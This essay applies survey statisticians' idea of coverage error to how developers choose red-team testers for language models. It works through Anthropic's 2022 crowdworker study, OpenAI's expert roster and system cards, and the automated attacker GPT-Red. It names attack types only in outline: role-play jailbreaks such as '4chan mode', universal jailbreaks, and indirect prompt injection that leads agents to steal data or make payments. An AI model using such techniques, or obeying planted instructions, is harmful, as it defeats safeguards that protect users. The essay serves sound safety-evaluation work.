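# Coverage error in the choice of red-team participants for language models

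## Red teaming, sampling frames and coverage error

Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail, to find its weaknesses before an attacker or the public does. With a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, people usually type prompts until the model does something its developer would not want, such as explaining how to make a weapon or encouraging a distressed user to self-harm. The glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming*, from the US standards institute NIST, describes organised testing for weak points in an AI system, often under controlled conditions and with the developers' cooperation. People use the term more loosely, and *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, objects that it has come to mean AI testing of every sort.

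Red-teaming exercises differ widely in who takes part. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated. Some of the manual ones required no particular expertise, while others required licensed professionals or security practitioners. These differences probably affect the findings, because a nurse and a malware author will type different things, and a tester who reads Yoruba can notice a bad answer in that language that other testers would miss.

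Survey statisticians have long dealt with a similar problem, in which the list they recruit respondents from leaves out part of the population they want to describe. They call the result coverage error. Their vocabulary applies fairly well to red teams, except that many red teams are not trying to estimate anything.

### Estimating a rate and finding a failure

A red team can estimate how often a model fails when a defined set of people make a defined set of requests. It can also try to discover failures nobody knew about.

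Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat the attack success rate, the fraction of attacks judged successful, as an estimate of a quantity in a population, much as the survival rate in a clinical trial estimates survival among future patients. The rate is meaningful only if someone has stated which attacks the population contains and what counts as success. They exempt red teaming that serves as an "existence proof", where the goal is to find one good example. Much of the work of Microsoft's red team is of this kind. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, argue that red teaming is not safety benchmarking, because a red team can find new kinds of harm, whereas a benchmark measures predefined ones.

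Confusing the two aims produces bad numbers, as happened in research on jailbreaks, which are inputs or conversations that get a model to do what its safety training forbids. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a study by Huang and colleagues that reported a success rate of 0.89 for a new jailbreaking method and 0.31 for an established one. For each harmful request, the new method sampled 392 responses and selected the most promising, while the established method got a single response. A request that works one time in a hundred has a 0.98 probability of working at least once in 392 tries, so much of the gap could come from the difference in counting. The study had compared a measure of whether a jailbreak ever succeeds, which is a discovery question, with a measure of how often one succeeds.

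### The target population and the frame

The target population is everyone the exercise is meant to represent. The sampling frame is the list or channel from which participants can be drawn. Lepkowski, in *Non-observation error in household surveys in developing countries*, a chapter of a United Nations handbook, warns that the two diverge and that final reports often ignore the difference. For example, a survey may leave out a remote province, yet its report still describes "the population" of the country. Undercoverage occurs when members of the target population are missing from the frame and so have no chance of selection. A frame can also have overcoverage, meaning that it includes people outside the target population.

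A developer might want to know how often its assistant gives dangerous advice about medicines to adults in one country, and recruit testers through an online crowdwork site. Adults who use the assistant but have no account on that site are undercovered, and choosing different testers from the site cannot include them. *TED-On* (2019) quotes Groves and colleagues as saying that coverage error "exists before the sample is drawn". It would remain even if every account holder took part. *Total Survey Error framework*, a set of course notes, gives the example of a firm with an outdated staff list. The ten people on the list earn 1,515 on average and the ten actual employees earn 1,475, so interviewing everyone on the list gives an average that is 40 too high.

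Sampling error can also affect the exercise, because the developer tests with only some account holders. A second sample would give a slightly different rate, and larger samples shrink the difference. Nonresponse occurs when people the developer invites decline or drop out. It shifts the result if those who decline would have found different things.

Measurement error can occur even when a red team has the right participants, so recruiting different people would not fix it. In surveys, it includes bad translations and questions that respondents misunderstand (*Big data, big problems*, 2021). In red teaming, it can come from the instructions given to attackers. Feffer and colleagues ran 22,500 attacks on five models with the same automated attacker, varying only its written instructions. Instructions that contained examples were associated with higher success rates, and those with explicit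 definitions of harm with lower ones. Scoring adds more error. Chouldechova and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which two systems each fail half the time and an automatic judge is right 80% of the time on each. Because the judge overcounts failures on one system and undercounts them on the other, the expected measured failure rates are 0.60 and 0.46.

These errors are harder to separate in practice than their definitions suggest. Someone who speaks none of the survey's languages might count as undercovered or as a nonrespondent, and Lepkowski reports no settled rule, only the advice to say which choice one made. Eckman and Kreuter, in *The Undercoverage–Nonresponse Tradeoff*, describe a telephone survey of people over 65 in which a man who would rather not take part finds it easier to say he is too young, so his refusal looks like undercoverage. The Federal Committee on Statistical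 Methodology's *Survey Coverage* (1990) went further and counted nonresponse as a kind of coverage error. The narrower usage, which keeps the two separate, suits red teams better because the remedies differ. Organizers can make a better offer to testers who declined, but they need a different list to reach testers who were never on any list.

### What undercoverage does to an estimate

Write $W$ for the share of the target population outside the frame, $\bar{Y}_c$ for the mean among those the frame covers and $\bar{Y}_u$ for the mean among those it misses. The true mean is a weighted average of the two, $(1-W)\bar{Y}_c + W\bar{Y}_u$. A sample from the frame estimates $\bar{Y}_c$. Subtracting the true mean from it leaves the formula that Lepkowski gives:

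$$\text{covered mean} - \text{true mean} = W \times (\bar{Y}_c - \bar{Y}_u)$$

Suppose the sampling frame covers 90% of users and misses 10%. The model fails in 1% of conversations with covered users and 8% of conversations with the rest, and everyone has the same number of conversations. The true failure rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 8% = 1.7%, but testers from the frame will find 1.0%. The bias is 0.1 × (1% − 8%), or minus 0.7 percentage points.

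Recruiting more testers from the same frame does not reduce coverage error, and it makes the developer more confident in the wrong rate. With 500 independent test conversations and an observed rate of 1.0%, the usual 95% margin of error is about 0.9 points, so the interval includes the true rate of 1.7%. With 10,000 conversations, the margin falls to 0.2 points, and the interval of 0.8% to 1.2% excludes the true rate. The coverage error stays at 0.7 points at any sample size, which is about the typical error of a random sample of 340 conversations from the whole user population.

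In *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) compared three surveys with official counts of first COVID-19 vaccine doses. The largest survey recruited active Facebook users and collected about 250,000 responses a week, but by May 2021 its estimate was 17 percentage points too high. An Ipsos panel of about 1,000 people, recruited by post and given internet access if they lacked it, was off by about 4 points. The researchers calculated that the Facebook survey was at one stage no more accurate than a simple random sample of fewer than ten people. Their method measures the combined effect of coverage, selection and response, so the error can't be attributed to undercoverage alone, but the large sample did not correct for any of the three.

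Kaur (2026) makes the corresponding point about AI systems in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, which lists two separate requirements. A test needs enough trials, and its inputs need to represent the conditions of deployment. A developer can add trials without making the inputs any more representative.

Undercoverage doesn't always matter. Coverage bias is the product of the share of people left out and the difference between them and the people covered, so it is zero if either is zero. When the Pew Research Center (2015) tested the effect of leaving Americans who were not online out of its surveys, results changed by 5 points or more on only 9 of 406 questions, and by one point or not at all on over two-thirds. *Internet Coverage Bias in Web Surveys in Europe* (Gaia, Sala and Respi, 2025) cites American research by Dutwin and Buskirk that found larger effects. Leaving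 out an offline group of under 10% produced biases of as much as 9% on several measures, and of at least 5% on more than 100 of 542. The paper also cites an Australian study that found mostly minor differences. Bias depends on both the question and the frame, so a red-team roster could be adequate for measuring rude answers but useless for measuring bad medical advice.

The pollsters' reassurance should probably carry less weight for red teams, because red teams measure much smaller quantities. An error of 0.7 points falls below Pew's five-point threshold, but in the example above it understates the true failure rate by two-fifths, and the missing tenth of users experience nearly half of all failures.

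A harder problem is that the people running the exercise can't observe either factor. Those outside the frame supply no data, and often no one knows how many of them there are. For *Undercoverage Rates and Undercoverage Bias in Traditional Housing Unit Listing*, Eckman and Kreuter (2013) sent fieldworkers to list the homes in areas that an American fertility survey had already listed, then checked how many known homes the second list missed. It missed 13.6%, with significant bias in the figures for pregnancies, birth control use and income. They could measure this only because they had two independent lists, and red teams seldom have a second one.

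### What undercoverage does to discovery

Discovery needs a different formula. Divide possible testers into groups, let $p_g$ be the chance that one tester from group $g$ triggers a certain failure during the exercise, and let $n_g$ be the number of testers from that group. If testers work independently, the chance that at least one of them finds the failure is

$$1 - \prod_g (1-p_g)^{n_g}$$

Each factor $(1-p_g)^{n_g}$ is the chance that everyone from that group misses it, and the product is the chance that everyone on the roster misses it. The calculation for 392 sampled responses has the same form, with a machine's repeated tries in place of people.

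Now suppose only one group can trigger the failure, such as a harmful reply that appears only when someone writes in a particular dialect, and each tester in that group finds it with probability $p = 0.2$. Two hundred testers from other groups have no chance of finding it. Five testers from the right group will find it with probability 1 − 0.8⁵, or 0.67, and ten with probability 0.89.

The result depends heavily on the strong assumption that outsiders have zero chance of finding the failure. An outsider might stumble on the dialect or paste in a translation. If each outsider had one chance in a thousand, 200 of them would find the failure with probability 0.18, slightly less than a single insider, and matching five insiders would take about 1,100. So adding outsiders can in principle make up for poor coverage in discovery when the failure is hard, but not impossible, for them to reach. The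 assumption that testers work independently is also doubtful. Testers who share a chat channel or a list of suggested tricks tend to try the same things, and the formula then overstates their chance of finding the failure.

The size of the missing group does not appear in this formula, although it is one of the factors that determine the error in estimation. A group that makes up one user in a thousand, with a failure rate of 8%, would shift the overall rate by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. For discovery, that same group may be the only way to find the failure. A roster built for discovery can therefore be deliberately unrepresentative, since a proportional sample of 200 users would quite likely contain nobody from the group. Dividing a limited number of testers among groups and estimating how many failures a roster has missed are separate problems.

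Coverage also affects how much evidence a clean result provides. Kaur's measure of evidence compares the chance that a procedure produces a harmful output if the model is unsafe with the chance if it is acceptably safe. If the two chances are equal, a clean result provides no evidence, however many trials are run. The 200 outsiders find nothing whether or not the dialect failure exists, so their clean result provides no evidence about it. If ten insiders found nothing, the odds that the failure exists would fall by a factor of about nine.

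### Users, speakers and threat actors

Exercises on language models claim to speak for at least three target populations, and a frame that serves one can fail another badly.

Users are the broadest population to sample. Most mean no harm and run into failures by accident. Bullwinkel and colleagues distinguish adversarial users, who try to defeat a model's safeguards, from benign users, who trigger harmful content unintentionally. They think the benign case is probably worse, even when the output is the same. A sampling frame for users has to include ordinary people of different ages, occupations and states of health. Security professionals are easy to recruit but are a poor substitute for this group.

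Red teams need a separate sampling frame for languages, because a sample can cover most of a population and still miss most of its languages. In Lepkowski's illustration, a country has 40 major languages and dialects, and a questionnaire in five of them reaches 80% of the population but only an eighth of the languages. A sixth translation would add 3% of the population, and a survey designer might reasonably decline to pay for it. For a red team, though, the untranslated languages could be exactly where the safeguards fail. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) notes that most testing remains limited to English. When Microsoft's team tested its Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish and Dutch, refusals and resistance to jailbreaks carried over surprisingly well from safety training in English alone, which is some evidence that this limit matters less than one would fear. Those languages have plenty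 of written text, however, and Bullwinkel and colleagues leave open whether the pattern holds for low-resource languages, which offer little text for training a model.

No sampling frame exists for threat actors, the people or groups who would use a model to do harm. Nobody keeps a register of people who intend to make a nerve agent, and such people have good reason to avoid being listed. Household surveys face a milder form of this problem. Lepkowski mentions informants who leave a resident off the household list because the person has debts or trouble with the law. Lohr, in *Coverage and Sampling*, describes special methods for sampling rare populations, but those methods require people who will answer. Red teams instead recruit testers to play the part of threat actors, so the quality of the exercise is limited by how closely the testers resemble real threat actors.

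Studies that use stand-ins for threat actors often measure uplift, which is how much better people do a harmful or dual-use task with a model than with other available tools. Average uplift is a mean over people, so the bias formula applies to it as it does to a failure rate. If the model helps threat actors more than it helps the stand-ins, the study will understate the danger, and adding more stand-ins will reduce the random error but not this bias.

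## Anthropic's 2022 crowdworkers

Anthropic ran one of the first large red-team exercises on language models between November 2021 and June 2022. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) published the attacks in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, along with a table describing some of the attackers, which few red teams have done. The models are long obsolete, but the table is still a useful example of what such a table can and cannot show about coverage.

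Anthropic recruited 324 US-based crowdworkers, people who do small paid jobs online, with 307 coming through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and 17 through Upwork, a freelancing site. Mechanical Turk workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 for every five conversations, and Upwork freelancers earned $20 an hour. Anthropic asked them to get an AI assistant to say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things" and let them choose the topics. After each message, the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one. The workers made 38,961 attacks on models of three sizes, with and without various safety measures.

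Anthropic let the workers decide what counted as harmful. It then trained a scoring model on their choices between replies and used that model to build two of the safety measures it was testing. If a group of people was missing from the workers, that could therefore affect both which failures they found and which replies later models learned to avoid.

### The frame and the survey

Anthropic asked the workers to fill in a short demographic survey, and 115 did. They were 54 men, 60 women and one non-binary person. None was aged 18–24, two were 65 or over, and two withheld their age. Seventy-four had a college or graduate degree, and 106 (92%) reported no disability. Ninety-four were white, ten Black, three Asian and one Hispanic. These counts come from the paper's table, and the percentages in its text differ slightly. All the ethnicity counts in the table add up to 115, so each person probably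 appears under only one heading. If so, a Hispanic worker who chose "White" would not be counted as Hispanic.

The sampling frame consisted of US workers with accounts on the two platforms, so it excluded everyone outside the country and every American who did no crowdwork on either platform. The 209 workers who skipped the survey were in the frame and on the roster, and their attacks are in the data. Their nonresponse limits only what anyone can know about the roster. Other workers had accounts but never took the job, and Ganguli and colleagues do not report how many.

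With 209 answers missing, the table is a weak guide to the whole roster. The share aged 18–24 could be anything from zero to 65%, though the upper figure is hardly plausible because it requires everyone who skipped the survey or withheld their age to have been that young. If the 115 respondents were a random draw from the 324 workers, and the two who withheld their age were older, a roster with seven or more workers aged 18–24 would have had less than a 5% chance of producing none in the survey. But the 115 chose to answer, and young workers may have been more likely to skip the survey.

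### Why nobody could test whether demographics mattered

Ganguli and colleagues collected the demographic data anonymously, so they could not examine whether a worker's background affected the type or success of the attacks. Each attack in the released data has an arbitrary worker number, so anyone can group the attacks by person. Nothing connects those numbers to the survey answers, so no one can pick out the attacks by the two oldest respondents or compare the graduates' attacks with everyone else's.

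Such comparisons would have hinted at the second factor in the coverage formula, the difference between people inside and outside the frame. If workers in their late fifties had found much the same failures as workers in their late twenties, the shortage of people over 65 would be less worrying. The researchers did estimate each worker's skill at drawing out harmful replies, and found that some were particularly effective and others were not.

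A random code shared between the survey and the attack log would have allowed the test without recording names. The test would have been crude. It could have compared men with women, but there were too few people to draw conclusions about Hispanic respondents (one) or those who did not report having no disability (nine). Later exercises went further and matched testers to the group harmed. Linking the data also creates a privacy risk. In a public dataset with a single non-binary respondent, a colleague might recognise that person's attacks, which were offensive because the job required it. Anthropic could have kept the link private and published only totals.

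### What the workers did not find

Some evidence of a gap comes from Anthropic's own staff, who attacked the models informally and found successful types of attack that were absent from the crowdworkers' data. One of these was asking a model to play a malevolent character, for example by entering "4chan mode", named after a message board known for abuse. The crowdworkers also made no attacks involving computer code, although the models' training data included Python. Ganguli and colleagues think a group with more domain experts might have tried some.

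This comparison does not isolate the effect of who the testers were. Staff knew the models well, and the crowdworkers' instructions never mentioned code, so some of the gap may be measurement error. Still, a second group of testers quickly found something that 38,961 attacks had not revealed, which is evidence against the idea that the volume of attacks had ensured adequate coverage.

The workers' expertise also limited how accurately they could score answers. Some asked the model for instructions for building a bomb or making methamphetamine, and Anthropic did not know whether those workers could tell a working answer from a useless one.

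### Fifty people and 80% of the attacks

About 50 of the workers produced about 80% of the attacks, or roughly 620 each, compared with 28 each for the other 274. An average over all the attacks therefore mostly reflects what those 50 people wrote.

The survey statistician Leslie Kish devised a measure of what such imbalance costs, the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

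In a survey, $w_i$ is the weight given to respondent $i$. Here it can stand for the number of attacks by worker $i$. The value of $n_{\text{eff}}$ ranges from 1, when one worker makes every attack, to the number of workers, when all of them make equally many. The formula comes from the variance of a weighted average. If workers' success rates vary independently around a common mean with variance $\sigma^2$, the differences between workers add $\sigma^2 \sum w_i^2 / (\sum w_i)^2 = \sigma^2 / n_{\text{eff}}$ to the variance of the overall average, which is the amount that $n_{\text{eff}}$ equally active workers would add.

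The 80% figure is enough to calculate a ceiling. For a given split, $n_{\text{eff}}$ is largest when the 50 prolific workers contributed equally among themselves and the other 274 did too. Each prolific worker then accounts for 0.8/50, or 1.6%, of the attacks, and each of the others for 0.2/274, or 0.073%. With shares as weights, the numerator is 1:

$$n_{\text{eff}} \le \frac{1}{50 \times 0.016^2 + 274 \times 0.00073^2} \approx \frac{1}{0.0128 + 0.00015} \approx 77$$

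So the 324 workers were equivalent to at most about 77 equally active ones. Any unevenness within the two groups lowers that number. For instance, if ten of the 50 had made half of all the attacks, it would be about 37. Ordinary surveys also lose effective sample size this way, though usually less. *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center survey (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), gives an effective sample size of 97 for a group of 127 respondents, a loss of about a quarter, compared with at least three-quarters for Anthropic's roster.

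The large number of attacks does little to make up for this, because attacks by the same person resemble each other. Some workers reused a template, asking for an insulting term for one group after another, which makes sense when pay is per set of conversations. Suppose that only a tenth of the variance in attack success lies between workers and the rest between attacks by the same worker. The variance of the overall average is then proportional to 0.1/77 + 0.9/38,961, about the same as for 760 independent attacks. The one-tenth is an assumption, but even a modest resemblance between a worker's attacks makes the effective sample much smaller than the number of attacks.

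Analysts can partly correct for this concentration by calculating each worker's success rate and then averaging over workers, although the rates for people with few attacks will be noisy. Ganguli and colleagues similarly refitted their main results with a statistical model that allowed for differences between workers. The results held, including the finding that larger models trained with human feedback were harder to attack. They had also assigned workers to models at random. The concentration is therefore a small problem for their comparison of models, but a much larger one for any estimate of how often people in general would succeed.

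The concentration of attacks among prolific workers does less harm to the discovery of failures. The other 274 workers still made about 7,800 attacks, and the prolific workers did not reduce the others' chance of finding a failure.

### Comparing the roster with chatbot users

Ganguli and colleagues compared their respondents with the US census and found them slightly whiter and much better educated. In 2022 there was hardly a population of chatbot users to compare them with. Now that there is, it makes a better target population than the US public, because users are the people who encounter a chatbot's failures.

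Gottfried and colleagues surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 and found that 49% used chatbots. The share was 66% among people aged 18–29, 61% at ages 30–49, 42% at 50–64 and 23% at 65 and over. Choosing representative red-team participants requires each age group's share of all users instead. If the four groups make up about 20%, 33%, 24% and 23% of US adults, then roughly 27% of users are under 30 and 11% are 65 or over. Only 2 of Anthropic's 115 respondents (under 2%) were 65 or over, so the respondents underrepresented this group about sixfold, even after accounting for its lower chatbot use.

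The shortage of young adults looks worse if the target is conversations. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, analysed OpenAI's records and found that users under 26 sent nearly half of all messages from adults. If the roster had nobody in that group, $W$ in the coverage formula would be close to one half. A model that failed young users twice as often as everyone else would then have a true failure rate about 1.5 times the rate measured with the roster.

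It is unknown whether young users encounter different failures, but they use chatbots differently. Gottfried and colleagues found that one in five adults under 30 turned to chatbots for emotional support or advice, twice the share among all adults. Reviewers who labelled a sample of the attacks Anthropic collected found that self-harm was among the less common topics.

The roster's gender balance is close to that of recent ChatGPT users. Men made up 47% of respondents, and Chatterji and colleagues found that 48% of active ChatGPT users in June 2025 had typically masculine first names, counting only names with a clear association. The figure was about 80% in the months after ChatGPT's release, so a roster matched to the first users would have been badly wrong by 2025. The age mix of users has also shifted. According to the yearly figures in Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026),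 adults under 30 were about eight times as likely as those 65 and over to have used ChatGPT in 2023, and about three times as likely in 2026.

The evidence on education is thinner. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing site, cites a 2025 analysis by the Brookings Institution, a think tank, which found that 57% of US adults, and 67% of those with at least a bachelor's degree, had used generative AI for personal purposes. Ganguli and colleagues used a census figure of 32.9% for the share of Americans with a degree, which implies that about 39% of users are graduates. Among Anthropic's respondents the share was 64%, though some of them may hold two-year degrees. Users are therefore better educated than the public, but probably much less educated than Anthropic's respondents. Education also affects what people ask for. Quartz, reporting on the OpenAI data, put work use at more than 46% for users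 with a degree and 37% for those without.

Both datasets have coverage problems too. Chatterji and colleagues excluded users who gave their age as under 18, and Gottfried and colleagues surveyed only adults, so neither dataset can show how badly a roster of adults represents teenagers. The Pew survey also covered only the US, while ChatGPT use was growing faster in low- and middle-income countries, all of which were outside Anthropic's sampling frame.

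### Google's similar admission

Google's researchers reported much the same weakness that year. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) describes a chatbot model that Google made safer with help from two groups of people, all in the US. One group, mostly volunteers, held conversations with the model, some meant to provoke unsafe replies. The other, crowdworkers from an outside vendor, rated the replies for safety. The researchers acknowledge that their crowdworkers "may not be fully reflective of the user base" and that people aged 25–34 were overrepresented, which they attribute to how the crowdworkers were recruited.

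| Age | Anthropic, survey respondents | LaMDA, conversations | LaMDA, safety ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 0% | 6% | 11% |
| 25–34 | 25% | 56% | 34% |
| 35–44 | 34% | 22% | 20% |
| 45–54 | 23% | 12% | 19% |
| 55–64 | 14% | 4% | 11% |
| 65+ | 2% | 0% | 4% |

Google's vendor supplied US crowdworkers, of whom 11% were aged 18–24 and 15% were Hispanic. Both groups do crowdwork, so their near absence from Anthropic's table may be due more to who took the job or answered the survey than to the sampling frame. The platforms differed, so this is only suggestive. People over 65 are scarce in all three columns, which looks more like a shortage in the places where developers recruit.

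Thoppilan and colleagues suggest broader recruiting or "some type of statistical estimation" as remedies. The second is usually done by weighting, which counts underrepresented people more heavily. Weighting could make Anthropic's two oldest respondents represent a tenth of all users, but this would reduce the effective sample size and make the results depend heavily on two people. Weighting could not correct for an age group with no respondents.

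It is unclear whether developers' reports from 2025 and 2026 still include demographic tables like these. If a report omits them, outsiders cannot compare its red-team participants with the product's users, even roughly.

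## OpenAI's invited experts and its automated tester

OpenAI recruited its outside testers mainly for their expertise. In 2023 it invited applications to a Red Teaming Network, a standing group of experts it could call on as new models arrived. It listed 26 fields, including chemistry, law, child safety and finance. It looked for demonstrated expertise in a relevant field, fluency in more than one language and no conflicts of interest, and it gave priority to geographic diversity. Applicants did not need technical skills or experience with AI. OpenAI would pay them for each project, under a non-disclosure agreement, and some might work as little as five to ten hours a year.

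This sampling frame was far wider than Anthropic's two crowdwork platforms in one country, since a doctor in Kenya or a lawyer in Brazil could apply. But it was narrower in another respect, because many ChatGPT users have no expertise to demonstrate in any of the 26 fields, and few of them would have seen the call before it closed on 1 December 2023.

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company assembles a team for a particular model. Staff begin with open questions about the model and with threat models, which set out what could go wrong and who might cause it. Ideally, each area of testing has hypotheses about "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what". Staff usually choose the first areas because they have seen early results, and outside testers then refine or widen the list. For GPT-4, OpenAI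 prioritised natural sciences, cybersecurity and power-seeking behaviour. For DALL-E 3, which generates images, misinformation and bias mattered more.

Statisticians call this purposive sampling, because the organizers pick people for what they are likely to contribute rather than at random. It is a sensible way to look for unknown failures, but nobody can use it to calculate how often a model fails its users.

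### The GPT-4o roster

GPT-4o was a model that could listen and speak as well as read. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the safety document OpenAI published with the model, reports that the company worked with more than 100 external testers, who together spoke 45 languages and had backgrounds in 29 countries.

These totals do not show who tested what in which language. Suppose a thorough exercise would cover ten areas, such as self-harm, fraud and privacy, in each of the 45 languages, making 450 combinations. Ten is a low figure, since OpenAI lists 13 categories for GPT-4o. If 100 testers each took a different combination, 350 combinations would have no tester.

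If each tester worked in English and one other language and handled two areas, together they could reach at most 200 of the 440 combinations outside English, fewer than half. To fill all 440, each tester would have to handle more than four areas, and OpenAI would have to spread the speakers evenly over 44 languages. A real roster probably has several Spanish speakers and only one speaker of some other languages. OpenAI has not published the breakdown, so the number of gaps is unknown.

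The final model had fewer testers than the total suggests. OpenAI ran four phases, with 10, 30, 65 and 65 people, so no more than 65 tested the final candidates. The figure of 45 languages covers the whole exercise, and some of their speakers may have seen only early versions. It also counts the languages that testers spoke, and they may not have tested in all of them. "Multilingual observations" is one of the 13 categories, alongside copyright and geolocation, which suggests that language was a topic for some testers rather than something OpenAI varied across every topic.

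The list of expertise is no more informative. OpenAI describes the testers' fields as self-reported, but its list has the same 26 fields as the 2023 call, in the same order, so testers probably chose from OpenAI's own categories. The list also doesn't show how many testers worked in each field. It would look the same if the roster had included 30 computer scientists and one specialist in child safety.

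Ahmad and colleagues name six characteristics that might matter when assembling a team: profession, education, gender, age, location and languages. OpenAI's description of the GPT-4o testers covers profession, location and languages but omits education, gender and age, all of which Anthropic had published for about a third of its crowdworkers.

The experts on the roster helped find a failure that was new to voice models. In rare cases, GPT-4o replied in an imitation of the user's own voice, and OpenAI built a detector to stop it. This failure probably did not depend on the speaker's language or profession, so gaps in the roster would have made it only slightly harder to find.

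### The case for experts

OpenAI argues for using experts mostly because they are better able to judge a model's answers. Ahmad and colleagues point out that as models become more capable, people need more knowledge to judge how risky an answer is. For example, scientists helped assess the biology protocols that OpenAI's o1 models wrote, which a layperson could not have done. Anthropic had the same problem in 2022, when it could not tell whether its crowdworkers recognised a working bomb recipe. Recruiting more people who cannot recognise a working recipe would add measurement error but little information.

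The argument has grown stronger since 2024. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra can find previously unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems, and few people can assess that kind of work. If testing keeps requiring more knowledge, the pool of qualified testers will shrink while the number of users grows, and the two populations will have less in common.

Ahmad and colleagues note that testers both write prompts and evaluate the replies. These jobs could be split, because expertise is needed mainly for evaluation. A toxicologist is the right person to judge advice about an overdose, but may not phrase the question as a frightened parent would. A developer could therefore recruit ordinary users to write the prompts and specialists to score the replies. This would not work for every threat, because a skilled attacker asks things that a layperson would never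 think of. Trials that compare biology experts with novices offer some evidence of how much that matters.

### What the 2026 system cards disclose

By 2026 OpenAI was publishing more detail about how it tested its models but less about who tested them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reports that four private red-teaming organizations tested the model for more than a month. They looked for universal jailbreaks in biology and cybersecurity, which are jailbreaks that work on many forbidden requests without redesign. OpenAI describes the testers' access in some detail, including that they could see its safety monitor's reasoning. It does not name the organizations or give the number of testers, their languages or their countries.

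For the Astra card, from September, OpenAI again used four unnamed private organizations, which may or may not be the same ones. The card names some other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the security firm Irregular, which ran fixed sets of tests. OpenAI also held a workshop with 25 scientific and biosecurity leaders, including virologists and synthetic biologists, who helped define threats but did not test the model. *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI's shorter summary for the same launch, mentions jailbreak testing and human red-teaming but does not identify the testers. An appendix of 22 September on two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, refers readers to the GPT-5.6 card for their safeguards.

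OpenAI may have good reasons for not disclosing these details. Testers who know how its safeguards work could become targets, and contractors may want confidentiality. But a headcount and a list of languages would reveal little sensitive information, and Ahmad and colleagues had included testers' backgrounds among the things a developer might disclose.

The omission matters most when testers find nothing. The four organizations that tested Astra found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. This result is good evidence of safety if the organizations use different methods and languages, but weaker if they have similar habits. OpenAI prefers organizations it has worked with over many launches because they already know its systems. That should make them more efficient, but they may also miss the same things each time.

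Tests of GPT-5.6 provide some evidence that a different tester can still find failures that other testing misses. OpenAI reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the model in several rounds and found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every one, often within hours. OpenAI also used over 700,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) on an automated search, and its fixes cut the success rate of the best jailbreak from that search to zero. The comparison is imperfect because the institute saw the exact wording of OpenAI's policies, which may have helped, and because the card does not give the order of the tests and fixes.

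OpenAI now has a way to estimate how often ordinary users encounter known failures that is probably more accurate than any group of invited experts. Before releasing GPT-5.6, it took past ChatGPT conversations, had the new model rewrite the last reply in each, and used software to label the results. From these labels, OpenAI estimated that about 8.6 replies in 100,000 would violate its harassment policy. When it tried the method on the previous model, the simulated rates typically differed from the real ones by a factor of 1.2. The method has a clear sampling frame, made up of text conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Users who opted out are undercovered, and the software can count only the kinds of failure it has labels for.

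### A machine that beats people at finding attacks

If software can attack a model better than people can, it might hardly matter which people are on the red team. The best evidence for this comes from OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), which announced an automated tester of the same name in July. OpenAI trained the tester by having it attack a group of other models. The tester earned a reward for causing a failure, and the other models earned one for resisting the attack and finishing their original task, so both sides improved.

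OpenAI compared GPT-Red, its automated tester, with human red-teamers on pre-specified scenarios of indirect prompt injection, with GPT-5.1 as the target. In this kind of attack, the attacker plants instructions in material an AI agent reads, such as a web page, that are meant to turn the agent away from what it was told to do. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the human red-teamers in 13%.

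These scenarios were not part of GPT-Red's training. The technical paper *GPT-Red* (Wallace, 2026) reports that the tester's skill also carried over to models it had not trained against. It broke into a live agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, and an early version discovered a new class of attack that worked over 95% of the time on GPT-5.1. It can also work around the clock. On this evidence, a developer with a fixed budget and a fixed list of scenarios should spend most of the budget on the automated tester.

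The size of the gap is harder to interpret, because OpenAI does not say how many attempts each side made. If people's combined effort on a scenario had a 13% chance of success, at least one of 13 independent efforts of the same quality would succeed 84% of the time (1 − 0.87¹³). Some of GPT-Red's advantage could therefore come from making more attempts. This hardly weakens the practical case for automation, since a machine can easily make many attempts, but it means the figures don't measure skill alone.

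A bigger limitation is that people had already decided what counted as a failure. OpenAI recreated the scenarios from a public competition on a platform run by the security company Gray Swan. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes the competition, which covered 37 unwanted behaviours and had the UK AI Security Institute and leading AI developers as sponsors. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI was one of the partners that built the arena with Gray Swan. The scenarios involve stealing private data, destroying data, compromising systems and making unintended payments, while an agent is coding or using a computer or other tools. They do not test whether a chatbot encourages a distressed teenager or gives bad medical advice, and OpenAI did not mention in its announcement which languages they used.

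The human score also depends on who competed. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier challenge on the same platform that was aimed at security researchers around the world. If the same group produced the 13%, the figure shows how GPT-Red compares with people who enter security competitions, but not how it would compare with nurses or Yoruba speakers on the failures they are best placed to notice.

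GPT-Red therefore found new ways to reach goals that people had set for it. In the discovery formula, a failure that no scenario can reveal has a discovery probability of zero, however much computing time the developer adds. In Feffer and colleagues' experiment, changing only an automated attacker's written instructions changed its success rate. With automation, coverage depends on the people who write the scenarios and instructions rather than on people who type the attacks.

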